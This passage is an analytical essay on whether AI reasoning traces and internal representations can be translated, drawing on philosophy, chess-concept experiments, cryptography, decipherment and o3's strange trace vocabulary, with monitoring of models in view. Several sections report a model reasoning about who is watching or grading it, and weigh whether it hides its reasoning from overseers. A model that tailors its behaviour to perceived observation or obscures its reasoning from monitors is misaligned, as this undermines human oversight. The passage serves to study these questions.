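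Cappelen and Dever also argue that the facts that fix meanings can vary between speakers, and so might be very different for an AI system. On a popular view, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses connects our use of the name to him. But if we had used names for whoever best fitted our descriptions, the descriptions would have fixed the reference instead. What GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, a web archive that supplied training data, extracts and stores text.

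If so, a monitor can't assume that familiar words have their familiar meanings. A program that prints "Lucie is high risk" might not mean that Lucie is high risk. (It also might, since unfamiliar facts could fix familiar meanings.)

An obvious worry is that this makes meaning too easy to find. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs and takes part in no conventions, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings differently, from the position of their quartz crystals.

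They reject Alex's claim because not just any facts can produce content. They compare meaning to a recession, which is a slowdown in economic growth. Creatures without banks or jobs could have a recession if their bartering slowed down, but not by all needing haircuts. Similarly, a system's states have content only if they do something like what content does for us, such as helping to explain the system's behavior.

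This answer deals with the rock but creates a difficulty for very alien content. Cappelen and Dever describe an AI system that guides the global economy and whose contents are probability distributions over strategies in certain games. To show that these are contents, someone has to show how they help the system guide the economy, which means starting to interpret them. If nobody can find such a role, we have no better reason to believe in these contents than in Alex's talking rock.

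Cappelen and Dever can fairly reply that knowing what a state is for isn't the same as knowing what it means. We might know that a signal marks a cause of early death without knowing which cause. But this reply defends only partly alien content, which an interpreter could begin to work out from what the state is for. For more extreme cases, they suggest asking why explaining action matters, then looking for something in the AI system that serves the same purpose. The same difficulty would arise, because finding that purpose would also help an interpreter.

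These arguments suggest that we could never have good grounds for attributing wholly alien content to a system, which is close to the weaker reading of Davidson's conclusion. They don't prove that such content is impossible. Cappelen and Dever themselves describe current AI systems as "fundamentally different, but not alien", partly because people built them for tasks such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones.

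### Phlogiston

Cappelen and Dever mention Kuhn's view of scientific revolutions as an earlier source of the idea of alien content. Kuhn took the word "incommensurable" from geometry, where it describes two lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square. In his later work, he called two theories incommensurable if there is no language into which both can be translated without loss. He thought translation usually failed only for a small group of terms that people have to learn together.

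Phlogiston was one of his examples. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that a metal gave off phlogiston when they heated it in air, leaving a powder behind. They also thought that air could absorb only so much phlogiston, which explained why a candle in a sealed jar goes out. In 1774, Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas, now called oxygen, in which candles burned brilliantly. He called it "dephlogisticated air", because air with little phlogiston in it should be able to absorb more.

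Translating "dephlogisticated air" as "oxygen" works well in a report about candles. But "dephlogisticated air is air that has lost its phlogiston" would become a false claim about oxygen, and readers couldn't tell why the chemist Joseph Priestley found it obvious. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed translating each use of such a term according to what Priestley was referring to. Kuhn replied that Priestley was using one expression with one meaning, and that a translation that keeps switching between terms hides the connections his reasoning depended on.

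Kuhn seems right about this, but historians still understand Priestley. They learn "phlogiston" and its related terms together, much as Priestley's students would have, and then explain them in modern English. Kuhn accepted this. He distinguished learning a language from translating it, and accused critics such as Davidson and Putnam of confusing the two.

Under the definition used here, translators may add terms to English if readers can learn to use them, so incommensurability doesn't amount to untranslatability in principle. English dictionaries already include "phlogiston", for example. Kuhn's examples show that word-for-word translation can fail badly when a language lacks a concept, and that teaching readers the concept can fix this.

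It helps historians, though, that Priestley was human and wrote for other people. Researchers have used chess to test whether people can also learn from a machine that produces moves without explanations.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) still recovered many human chess concepts from its activations. Working on the same problem apparently led the program to some of the ideas that people use.

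The overlap may be only partial. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a different chess network. They could detect them with up to about 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. They call the deeper representations "alien". That seems premature. The human concepts may be harder to detect because the last layers drop information that isn't needed to choose a move, rather than because machine concepts have replaced them.

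Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the machine's own concepts directly. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, to compare with AlphaZero's activations. For a given position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and some worse alternatives, and looked for a *v* with few non-zero entries such that, at every step *t*,

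> *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*)

Here *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred sequence and *z*⁻ for those along a worse one. Roughly, the concept has to be at least as present in the preferred sequence as in the worse one.

Schut and colleagues then filtered the candidate concepts. They used each one to select example positions and trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on them, to see whether it would choose better moves in new positions. This student had to be a version that agreed with its teacher on fewer than 20% of the relevant moves, and they report that this requirement eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. To find concepts that were new to people, they kept those that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

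Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. They first tried to solve puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
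|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour helps White because the pawn move weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen and come out better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

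The grandmasters' scores nearly doubled overall, but this is weak evidence that they learned the particular concepts. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have encouraged them to look for strange moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment with AI students included a comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the one with grandmasters had no such group.

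That comparison matters for a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends for machine discoveries. A machine meets the standard if it communicates what it has learned in a form that measurably improves a person's performance beyond what the person could achieve by studying the data alone. The grandmasters studied only examples, so researchers would still have to show that some explanation of the concept helped them more than the examples did.

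Nobody could give the chess players a good explanation. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what some of the puzzles for a single concept have in common. If the players did learn the concept, they learned it without a translation, as a child learns a first language. Learning this way may be enough for a chess player, but a monitor usually needs to explain the model's reasoning to somebody else.

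### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will have to invent words for machine concepts. They accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but point out that without the word "house", it would be hard to talk about houses because we would have to describe one every time, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat".

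To test this, researchers added a new word to Gemma, a Google language model, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. They trained it on responses that Gemma had rated highly, so that the word would stand for the model's own idea of a good response. When asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote ones that it later scored 3.8 out of 5 on average. When it was asked for "extremely not" good ones, the average was 3.2. The word affected the responses somewhat, but people still couldn't tell from it what Gemma's standard was.

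In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word and asked Gemma to describe it in English. They then replaced the word with that description to see whether Gemma behaved the same way, which is the kind of check the reader of "zum" needed.

One of the new words made Gemma answer in a single sentence. When asked for synonyms, Gemma offered "lack", and asking for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. The models were evidently using "lack" in a way that no English speaker does. But we can easily translate it as something like "brief", so a model that uses a word in an alien way needn't have a concept that we lack.

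Across seven concepts, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour on average, and Gemma's longer descriptions produced 83%. For a word that made Gemma use "like" very often, the descriptions produced only 32% of the change. Anyone can describe that behaviour in a few words of English, so Gemma's failure doesn't mean that the behaviour is hard to describe. But all seven concepts were human ones, and a model might find it harder to describe a concept that only machines have.

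*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, October 2026) tested whether language models could explain the moves of Stockfish, the strongest chess program. Each explanation had to name a feature that was present after Stockfish's move and absent after a worse one, and was scored on positions the model hadn't seen. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% when asked directly. One of its explanations was that the queens were on d1 and a5, which was true but irrelevant. Its score rose to 29.6% when it first built a collection of useful features by testing its ideas on 200,000 positions.

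Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations from the second method about 60% of the time, though the margin of error includes an even split. Press and Golubev didn't test whether the explanations improved anyone's play or matched Stockfish's internal reasoning. The low scores also don't show that Stockfish has concepts we lack. It evaluates millions of positions per second, so it may choose a move because of all that calculation rather than any single idea.

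### Do teachable concepts tell us about unteachable ones?

If the grandmasters did learn from AlphaZero, people can learn at least some concepts that previously existed only in a machine. But the experiment doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Suppose it has 500 concepts. Researchers who first filtered out the ones that were hard to teach might find that grandmasters improved on eight out of 13, whether people could learn all 500 or only 20.

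The result still has some value despite the filtering. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that they could teach to another neural network built like the teacher, which didn't guarantee that the grandmasters could learn any of them. The grandmasters didn't improve on five of the concepts, but that isn't evidence of a human limit, because they saw few puzzles and had little time.

Better evidence of a limit would be a concept that many different AI systems could learn from examples but that people couldn't learn by any method, even after years of trying. It would alarm anyone who wanted humans to read a model's notes, but it would not be untranslatable in principle, because other AI systems would have learned it.

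A concept that no other system could learn would be a stronger candidate. Schut and colleagues wouldn't count it as a concept, because they define a concept as a unit of knowledge and treat being teachable to another agent as a key part of that definition. The definition suits their experiment, but it can't settle whether unteachable concepts exist.

On a looser definition, a concept might be any pattern that a system relies on across many situations. Even then, a copy of the system would have the concept, and if the system were a language model, the copy would also know English. The concept would be untranslatable in principle only if the copy could never explain it in English, even with new words. Cappelen and Dever don't argue that any such concept exists, and an experiment that looks for successful teaching couldn't find one.

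## Can limits on information or computing power put a translation out of reach?

Even if everything in a notation has a good English equivalent, an outsider may fail to find it. She might have too little text to tell the right translation from the wrong ones, or the search might take more computing power than anyone has. Cryptographers have studied both obstacles and can sometimes measure them.

### How much text a codebreaker needs

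In a simple substitution cipher, each letter always stands for one particular letter. If all you have is the word "XQQ", it could mean "all", "see", "too" or "egg". A longer text rules out more of the possible keys. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, worked out roughly how much text it takes until only one key gives a sensible reading. This length is the unicity distance:

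> U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the number of bits needed to identify the right key. D is the redundancy of the underlying language, the number of bits per letter that carry no information because ordinary text is predictable.

There are 26! ways to rearrange the alphabet, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so picking one out takes log₂(26!), or about 88 bits. A letter chosen at random carries log₂(26), or about 4.7 bits. Letters in ordinary English text are easier to guess (after a q, you can expect a u), so each carries only about 1.5 bits. The other 3.2 bits are redundancy. The unicity distance is therefore 88 / 3.2, or about 28 letters.

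The formula works because a wrong key turns the text into near-random letters, and *n* random letters have only about a 1 in 2^(3.2*n*) chance of looking like English. With 2⁸⁸ keys to try, about 2^(88 − 3.2*n*) wrong ones should produce text that looks like English. For 20 letters, that is 2²⁴, or about 17 million keys. For 30 letters, it is 2⁻⁸, so there is less than a 1% chance that any wrong key does.

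But even when a text is long enough to have only one solution, the reader still has to find it, as the textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* stresses. Trying every key to a substitution cipher at a billion a second would take about 13 billion years. People still solve these ciphers by hand for fun, because they can guess a common word, fill in its letters elsewhere and build up the key piece by piece. For some other ciphers, nobody knows a shortcut like this, so a text may have exactly one sensible reading and still be untranslatable in practice. A text shorter than the unicity distance is untranslatable because it provides too little evidence to settle on one reading, which more text would provide.

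The unicity distance also grows as redundancy shrinks. If Andresen is right that efficiency pushes models towards terser notes, outsiders will need more of those notes to interpret them. The effect is modest for a simple substitution cipher, where cutting redundancy to half a bit per letter would raise the distance from 28 letters to 176. A model's notation could be much harder to interpret, because its "key" might be an entire vocabulary rather than a rearranged alphabet.

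### A random key as long as the message

Suppose someone has shifted each letter of a five-letter word by its own random amount, and the result is WNAIW. One set of shifts turns this back into RIVER, and another turns it into WATER. Every other five-letter word has its own set of shifts, and all the sets are equally likely. A reader with unlimited computing power could list every possible reading, but the list would contain every five-letter word.

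A longer message doesn't help. Each extra letter adds 4.7 bits to the key, while the redundancy of English provides only 3.2 bits of information about it. The gap grows with every letter, so there is no unicity distance.

This is the strongest barrier in cryptography, but it makes a text untranslatable only with the evidence available. Anyone with a copy of the key could read the message immediately. If the only copy of the key is destroyed, nobody will ever read the message, but only because that evidence no longer exists.

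A model's working notes can't stay out of reach in this way for someone who has the whole system. Later steps in the model's reasoning have to use the notes, so whatever determines how they use them must be in the model's weights or in the material it is processing.

### When the translator has the system too

Shannon's formula applies to a reader who has only the text. A developer who also has the model has the key, even if she can't recognise it among billions of numbers. She can also generate as much new text as she likes and test individual marks, as the experimenters did with "ruk".

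An investigator who has only transcripts could be at an enormous disadvantage. Suppose she knows only that the notes come from some model with 10 billion weights of 16 bits each. In the worst case, the key is all 160 billion bits. If the notes had the redundancy of English, she would need 50 billion letters of them to determine it, about as much as in 100,000 books. This example illustrates the problem but is far too pessimistic, since she only needs to know how the model uses its notation, and most of the weights do other things.

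Having the model doesn't make the work easy, however. Running it once takes little computation, but finding out what a mark does in every situation might take more than anyone could carry out, which would make the notation untranslatable in practice. The developer also has to put what she learns into English, which a codebreaker doesn't have to do because the hidden message was already in English.

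### Linear B and Linear A

Archaeologists have often had to work from text alone. People in Crete used two scripts, Linear A and Linear B, in the second millennium BC, and Linear B was also used on the Greek mainland. More than 57,000 signs of Linear B survive, on over 4,600 tablets and other objects, but only about 7,400 of Linear A, on some 1,400 objects.

Michael Ventris, a British architect, deciphered Linear B in 1952 without any bilingual text. The script has nearly 90 signs, too many for an alphabet and too few for a system with one sign per word, so he assumed that most of them stood for syllables. The American classicist Alice Kober had found sets of words that began alike but ended differently, as inflected words do in Latin. Ventris assumed that the signs where these words diverged often shared a consonant but had different vowels. This let him sort signs into a grid by shared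 consonant and shared vowel before he knew how any of them sounded.

He then guessed that some words that appeared only on the Cretan tablets were the names of Cretan towns, such as Knossos and Amnisos. Each guess suggested sounds for whole rows and columns of the grid, and other words gradually became readable as Greek. Ventris had not assumed the language was Greek, and for years had expected it to be related to Etruscan.

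Ventris's values also worked on a tablet he had not used, which helps answer the objection that somebody with enough freedom could find Greek in anything. The archaeologist Carl Blegen, whose team had dug up the tablet at Pylos, on the mainland, tried the values on it in 1953. One word came out as *ti-ri-po-de*, beside a drawing of a tripod with the numeral 2. Other words came out as "four-eared", "three-eared" and "earless", next to drawings of vessels with four handles, three handles and none. If somebody had assigned the sounds at random from 60 syllables, the chance of getting *ti-ri-po-de* in the right place would have been about one in 13 million.

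Someone translating a model's notation can run the same test by setting some traces aside until she has finished her dictionary. The test works best if those traces contain something like the drawings, such as a calculation she can check herself.

Linear A remains mostly unread, only partly because less of it survives than of Linear B. A key that rearranges 87 distinct signs contains about 440 bits. Even if each sign of text had only two bits of redundancy, around 220 signs of text would be enough to find the key if we knew the underlying language. Scholars can already sound out many Linear A words because the script shares many signs with Linear B, but they don't know the language, and most of the texts are short lists of names and goods.

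Scholars have still translated a few words of Linear A. *Ku-ro* appears at the end of lists, before a number that is the sum of the entries, so it evidently means "total". They can't translate the rest from the existing evidence, but finding a long bilingual inscription could change that.

### Learning to translate without paired examples

Ventris had no Linear B sentences paired with translations into a language he knew. Researchers who want to understand sperm whales have the same problem. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked how much whale text it would take to find a good translator without any such pairs.

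The method starts with a large collection of possible translators, each of which turns every whale text into an English one. It also requires a way to judge how plausible an English text is as something a whale might say, which a language model could perhaps provide. It then chooses the translator whose output is the most plausible overall. A translator that confuses "reef" with "ocean basin" might still produce one plausible sentence, but it will eventually produce an implausible one, such as a sentence that puts sea turtles at the bottom of the deep ocean.

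In one of their two mathematical models, a certain share α of all texts is nonsense that neither whales nor English speakers would produce. Suppose a translator gets a fraction ε of texts wrong. Each text then has a chance of roughly εα of exposing it, by coming out as nonsense. To eliminate every translator this bad from a collection of size |Θ|, you need a number of texts *m* of about

> *m* ≈ ln|Θ| / (εα)

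up to a constant factor. This has the same form as Shannon's formula, with the size of the key on top and the amount that each piece of text rules out underneath. If describing a translator takes a million bits, one text in ten is nonsense, and you can tolerate errors in 1% of texts, you need roughly 700 million texts. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can do much better. If the language doesn't contain enough different texts, some errors will remain however long you listen.

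Goldwasser and colleagues' other model represents each language as a network of facts, such as which animals eat which. In this model, more complex languages are *easier* to translate, because each thing takes part in more facts and fewer wrong translations fit them all. This is encouraging for translating an elaborate notation, but both models are very simplified, and they were tested only on artificial data. Their bounds also cover only how much text is needed, so finding the best translator might still take more computation than any computer could manage.

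The theory assumes that the collection contains a correct translator, so it can't be used to determine whether a notation is translatable in principle. The plausibility test is also a weak point when the writer is a model. If the correct translation of a model's notes would seem very unlikely to people, the method will tend to select a more ordinary one, and those notes may be the ones a monitor most needs to understand.

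### Matching one model's numbers to another's

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system called vec2vec that translates between the internal languages of real AI systems. It works on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Different models produce lists that look completely unrelated, even for the same text. Vec2vec converts one model's embeddings into another's without using any pairs, meaning examples of the same text embedded by both models.

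vec2vec carries each embedding into a shared space and then out into the other model's space. During training, a second network tries to tell converted embeddings from real ones, and vec2vec learns to fool it. That alone would allow it to turn a sentence about cats into a realistic embedding of a sentence about taxes. So the training also requires an embedding to survive a round trip, and requires similar texts to stay similar after conversion.

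Jha and colleagues trained their converter on embeddings of a million passages from each model, with no passages in common. They then converted embeddings of new passages and looked for the nearest match among 8,192 candidates. For models from unrelated families, the nearest match was correct 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair. On medical records, which were very different from the training text, this fell to between 1% and 60%.

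More data helped, much as Shannon's formula would suggest. For one pair of models, vec2vec found the right match only 1% of the time with 10,000 embeddings from the first model, but 81% of the time with 50,000.

Training was also unreliable. In a test on unrelated models, only three of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several attempts in their main results. This was probably a practical limit, since the necessary information was already there and a better search later found it. The much simpler method in Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) ran on an ordinary processor in under ten minutes. With only about 26,000 sentences from each model, it found the right match at least 96% of the time for every pair.

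vec2vec relies on the idea that capable models come to represent the world in the same way, whatever their training. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that this holds only roughly between models of images and models of text. They compared which items each model places closest together. In a collection of 1,024 captioned images, an image model and a text model agreed on about 14% of an item's ten nearest neighbours. In a collection of 15 million, they agreed on less than 1%. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the ten nearest neighbours are much closer together in a larger collection, so at least part of the drop comes from comparing the models at a finer scale.

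Either way, this is a limited objection to vec2vec, because Koepke and colleagues found that models trained on the same kind of data continued to agree in larger collections. The objection is more relevant to a reasoning system that learned from something other than human text, because its states might match English only in broad outline.

Embeddings are also an easy case because each one represents an existing text, whereas a model's state halfway through a proof might not match any sentence that anyone has written.

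### When more of the same evidence is useless

A translator without paired examples can also fail because the evidence has a symmetry. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained a small model on arithmetic in two artificial languages with no words in common. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like hours on a clock. Suppose you have to work out which word means which number using only a list of correct additions. If you double every number, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is also correct. There are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers that keep every addition correct, including the one that changes nothing.

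A second list of additions doesn't rule out any of the possible relabellings. But if you also learn which of two numbers is larger, only the trivial relabelling remains.

More computing power doesn't help with a symmetry either. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, had a program match colours using only their similarities to one another. With nine hues spaced evenly around a circle, every rotation of the circle fits equally well, and 64 times as much searching made almost no difference. When they matched representations from 93 layers of vision models this way, choosing a less regular set of nine colours cut the rate of badly wrong matches from 75% to 2%.

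Perfect symmetries are probably rare in natural data. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) proved two results under certain assumptions. If the data have no symmetry, only the right mapping between two models' representations fits exactly, and almost any small irregularity is enough to break a symmetry. Near-symmetries can still cause wrong matches. When the team matched models trained on photographs of faces, 28 of 35 attempts succeeded, and the other seven matched faces with their mirror images.

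These cases can't be translated from the available evidence, and the translator needs a different kind. An investigator with only transcripts could collect thousands more without making progress, while someone with access to the model could choose a new problem that distinguishes between the remaining readings. The symmetry between readings would amount to Quine's indeterminacy only if it persisted under every possible test.

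### How long would an exact description be?

A translation might also be too long to read. If a model's internal state at one point is a list of 4,096 16-bit numbers, it can hold at most 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so specifying the state exactly takes about 3,950 tokens. Those tokens would look random, and an exact description in ordinary English, at about 1.5 bits a letter, would be around 9,000 words long. The model produces a new state at every layer for every token it processes.

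But a description like this would only name the state. You could read all 4,096 numbers without learning when the state occurs or what the model does next. A much shorter name, such as "the state at layer 30 after the 500th token of this trace", is just as unhelpful, even though it identifies the state exactly for anyone who has the model and the trace.

A translation can leave out most of a state's 65,536 bits. If thousands of slightly different states all lead the model to recheck a sum, "this sum is doubtful" may translate them all. So 65,536 bits is an upper limit on what a state could contain, and its actual content may fit in a sentence.

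A translation may also be too long to read in practice. Suppose a model is deciding whether to approve a loan, and one state in its reasoning combines 5,000 small considerations, each of which affects the result. At 12 words each, a full translation of that state would be 60,000 words, about the length of a short novel. A trace with 1,000 such states would come to 60 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

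Even if every sentence of that translation were correct and easy to understand, the trace would still be untranslatable in practice for a human reader. A summary would be readable, but it would have to leave out considerations that affected the decision. A program could search the full translation for the few sentences that mattered most, but people would then have to trust the program's choice.

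## Do the strange words in reasoning traces mean anything?

A reader may be unable to understand even a few lines of a reasoning trace if the words no longer have their usual meanings. The best-known examples come from OpenAI's o3, which wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Researchers have counted o3's odd words, tracked them through training and asked o3 to explain them.

### How o3 uses its odd words

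In a September 2025 study for OpenAI and Apollo Research, Bronson Schoen and colleagues compared how often words appear in o3's reasoning and in web text from around 2017. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the reasoning. 1a3orn notes that "marinade" was 8,344 times as common as in normal text when o3 answered science questions, and 6,943 times as common in tests of whether it would misbehave.

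These ratios are so large partly because the words are rare elsewhere. If "marinade" normally occurs once in ten million words, 8,344 times that rate is about once every 1,200 words, which is still very often for a model answering science questions.

"Marinade" was slightly more common on the science questions than in the misbehaviour tests. This is evidence against the idea that o3 uses such words to hide its reasoning from people. If it did, we would expect more of them in the misbehaviour tests, where a human is more likely to be checking.

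An interpreter needs to see a word in different contexts to work out what it means. One reader of the published transcripts counted 114 uses of "marinade", and 100 of them were in the exact phrase "they parted disclaim marinade", which makes it hard to tell what the word adds to the phrase. There is more evidence for "overshadow". o3 once wrote that a company policy "overshadows" the user's instruction because developers' instructions outrank users', so there it clearly means "overrides". But o3 also wrote "They may test overshadow", where the word seems to be a noun and could mean almost anything.

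Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"), describes a podcast interview in which Schoen roughly estimated how often several of these words were used in something close to their English meaning. He thought this was true about a third of the time, and the other two thirds were too vague for him to tell. Those vague uses may still have had a meaning, even though an experienced reader couldn't say what it was.

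Schoen offers a translation of "craft", a word o3 uses often. The model writes its private reasoning in one channel and its reply to the user in another, and he thinks it uses "craft" to mean moving from the first to the second, as in "let's craft message to final".

Some of o3's odd wording may be an exaggerated form of a habit that models also have in conversation. o3 writes things like "Let's vantage", turning a noun into a verb. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse rare sequences of words and verbs made from nouns when they talk to people.

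### Before safety training

Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya later studied o3 at an earlier stage, during reinforcement learning to improve its abilities and before any safety training. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), they looked at how often the model reasoned about who or what might be grading or watching it.

Early in this training, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and they more often referred to something outside the task's story, such as whatever would score the model's answer.

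This is semantic drift, and readers could work out roughly what the drifted words had come to mean. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed a lot of manual review to find these words because they look so ordinary. A monitor would at least notice that "marinade" is odd in the middle of a chemistry problem, but it could easily take "watchers might check" as plain English about characters in the scenario.

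"Redwood" is a harder case. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly guessed that it was being tested but wrongly named the safety group Redwood Research as the tester. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may not have been mistaken, because it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In their five tests, o3 used the word more often than "OpenAI".

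An interpreter can attribute this to a false belief or to an unusual use of the word, as with Davidson's ketch and yawl. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the word's use varied but generally related to deception, evaluation or alignment. This favours the broader meaning, although the model might use the word in both senses.

Sometimes a single trace supports two readings. o3 often writes "Myself" with a capital letter, and Schoen thinks this tends to mean the part of the model that reasons in private, rather than the ChatGPT that talks to users. One trace contains "Myself (analysis channel) is internal", which fits his reading, but shortly afterwards it contains "Myself as ChatGPT", which doesn't seem to fit. The blogger nostalgebraist, who has read many of these traces, thinks "Myself" is usually interchangeable with "I" or "we".

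Repetitive strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer at this stage than in the released o3. Schoen concluded, to his surprise, that most of the repetition came from safety training, in which OpenAI trained the model directly on examples of reasoning text. The drift and the loops therefore probably have different causes, so evidence that the loops are useless doesn't show that the drifted words are useless too.

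### Shorthand, drift or by-product

People who have studied these traces disagree about where the words come from. Some think the words are a private shorthand that helps the model. Schoen compares the earlier traces to the notes he writes on his phone, which probably no one else could read.

Another view is that the words have drifted without becoming more useful. 1a3orn compares this to how the language of people isolated on an island for four centuries would change, without necessarily suiting the island any better than the old one did.

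The words could also be a by-product of training. Reinforcement learning may strengthen them just because they appear alongside a good step, much as an athlete who wins a few big games in red socks may keep wearing them even though they had nothing to do with the wins.

These views make different predictions:

| View | If researchers delete the words | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | Performance falls a lot | The words follow the frequency pattern of human languages, with a few very common words and many rare ones |
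| Drift without added function | Performance falls where a word carried information | Training the model to write plain English costs nothing |
| By-product | Performance falls slightly or not at all | The words have unusually little effect on later steps |

More than one view could be right. 1a3orn suggests that a string might start as an accident and later become useful. A word's origin also doesn't determine whether it means anything. "Watchers" may have spread through o3's reasoning by accident, but a reader who takes it to mean "whoever is checking" will often follow the reasoning correctly.

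Meta's training of a coding model called CWM provides some evidence for the by-product view. Gibberish usually lowered the model's rewards and became less common early in reinforcement learning. But it could increase again later, when some attempts containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them.

When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, rewarded its R1 model for reasoning in a single language, the model's performance fell slightly. This is evidence against pure drift, because if switching languages had no benefit, preventing it shouldn't have hurt performance. But it doesn't mean that R1 had invented a better language. People who know two languages also mix them in hurried notes, and the reward would have discouraged that kind of mixing too.

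1a3orn examined a later model, DeepSeek V3.2, whose shorthand could take more tokens than the full words. The model had to work out the order of events named after animals. As its traces went on, it dropped verbs and shortened the names, so that "dog" became "Dg" and "fish" became "Fs". This looked like a way to save tokens, because DeepSeek penalises long reasoning, but "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and would have taken 89 with the full words.

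The occasional Chinese in such traces is another clue. One open model wrote 也不知到, which makes no sense, evidently in place of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters of the two phrases sound the same, so a person typing Chinese by its sound could easily pick the wrong one. Since a language model doesn't type, it probably learned the mistake from people who do. In both cases, the strange text looks like an imitation of human notes, and people who read hurried notes can learn to read it.

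o3's vocabulary is harder to explain in this way, since nobody seems to write notes full of "vantage" and "illusions". 1a3orn and nostalgebraist suspect that a flaw in o3's training is responsible. nostalgebraist points out that many models from other companies, some of them more capable than o3, write much more ordinary English.

Schoen replies that those companies may have trained their models' reasoning to look readable, in which case we can learn little from their traces about what happens without such training. nostalgebraist objects that if unknown training can explain every readable trace, no readable trace could ever count against Schoen's view. Both have a point, and comparing different companies' models can't settle the dispute unless the companies reveal how they trained them.

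### How legible are other models' traces?

Arun Jose attempted a broader comparison of 14 reasoning models in a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each trace, with higher scores for less legible text. DeepSeek's R1 averaged 4.30, and R1-Zero, an earlier version trained without examples of readable reasoning, averaged 4.59. QwQ averaged 3.78, and smaller models trained on R1's output averaged about 3.3.

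The R1 result puzzled nostalgebraist, who had used the model a lot and found its reasoning long but readable. Anyone can download R1, so many companies run it on their own servers, and Jose had used a service that passes requests to them. nostalgebraist argued that some of these companies had set the model up badly. On a faulty server, R1 sometimes produced what looked like words picked at random, in its answers as well as its reasoning.

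Jose answered that the servers with readable output seemed to be the ones running a compressed copy of R1, with its weights rounded to save memory. When he excluded those, he still found illegible reasoning fairly consistently.

In April 2026, nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with Jose's code and a different server. nostalgebraist's *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports the results of asking R1 100 difficult science questions, three times each. Both servers apparently used the same kind of compression, so that couldn't explain the difference between them:

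| | Jose's server (Targon) | nostalgebraist's server (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The new server's better answers suggest that it was running R1 properly and that the old one wasn't. On the questions where the old server's traces were least legible, R1 answered incorrectly 78% of the time on the old server and 48% of the time on the new one.

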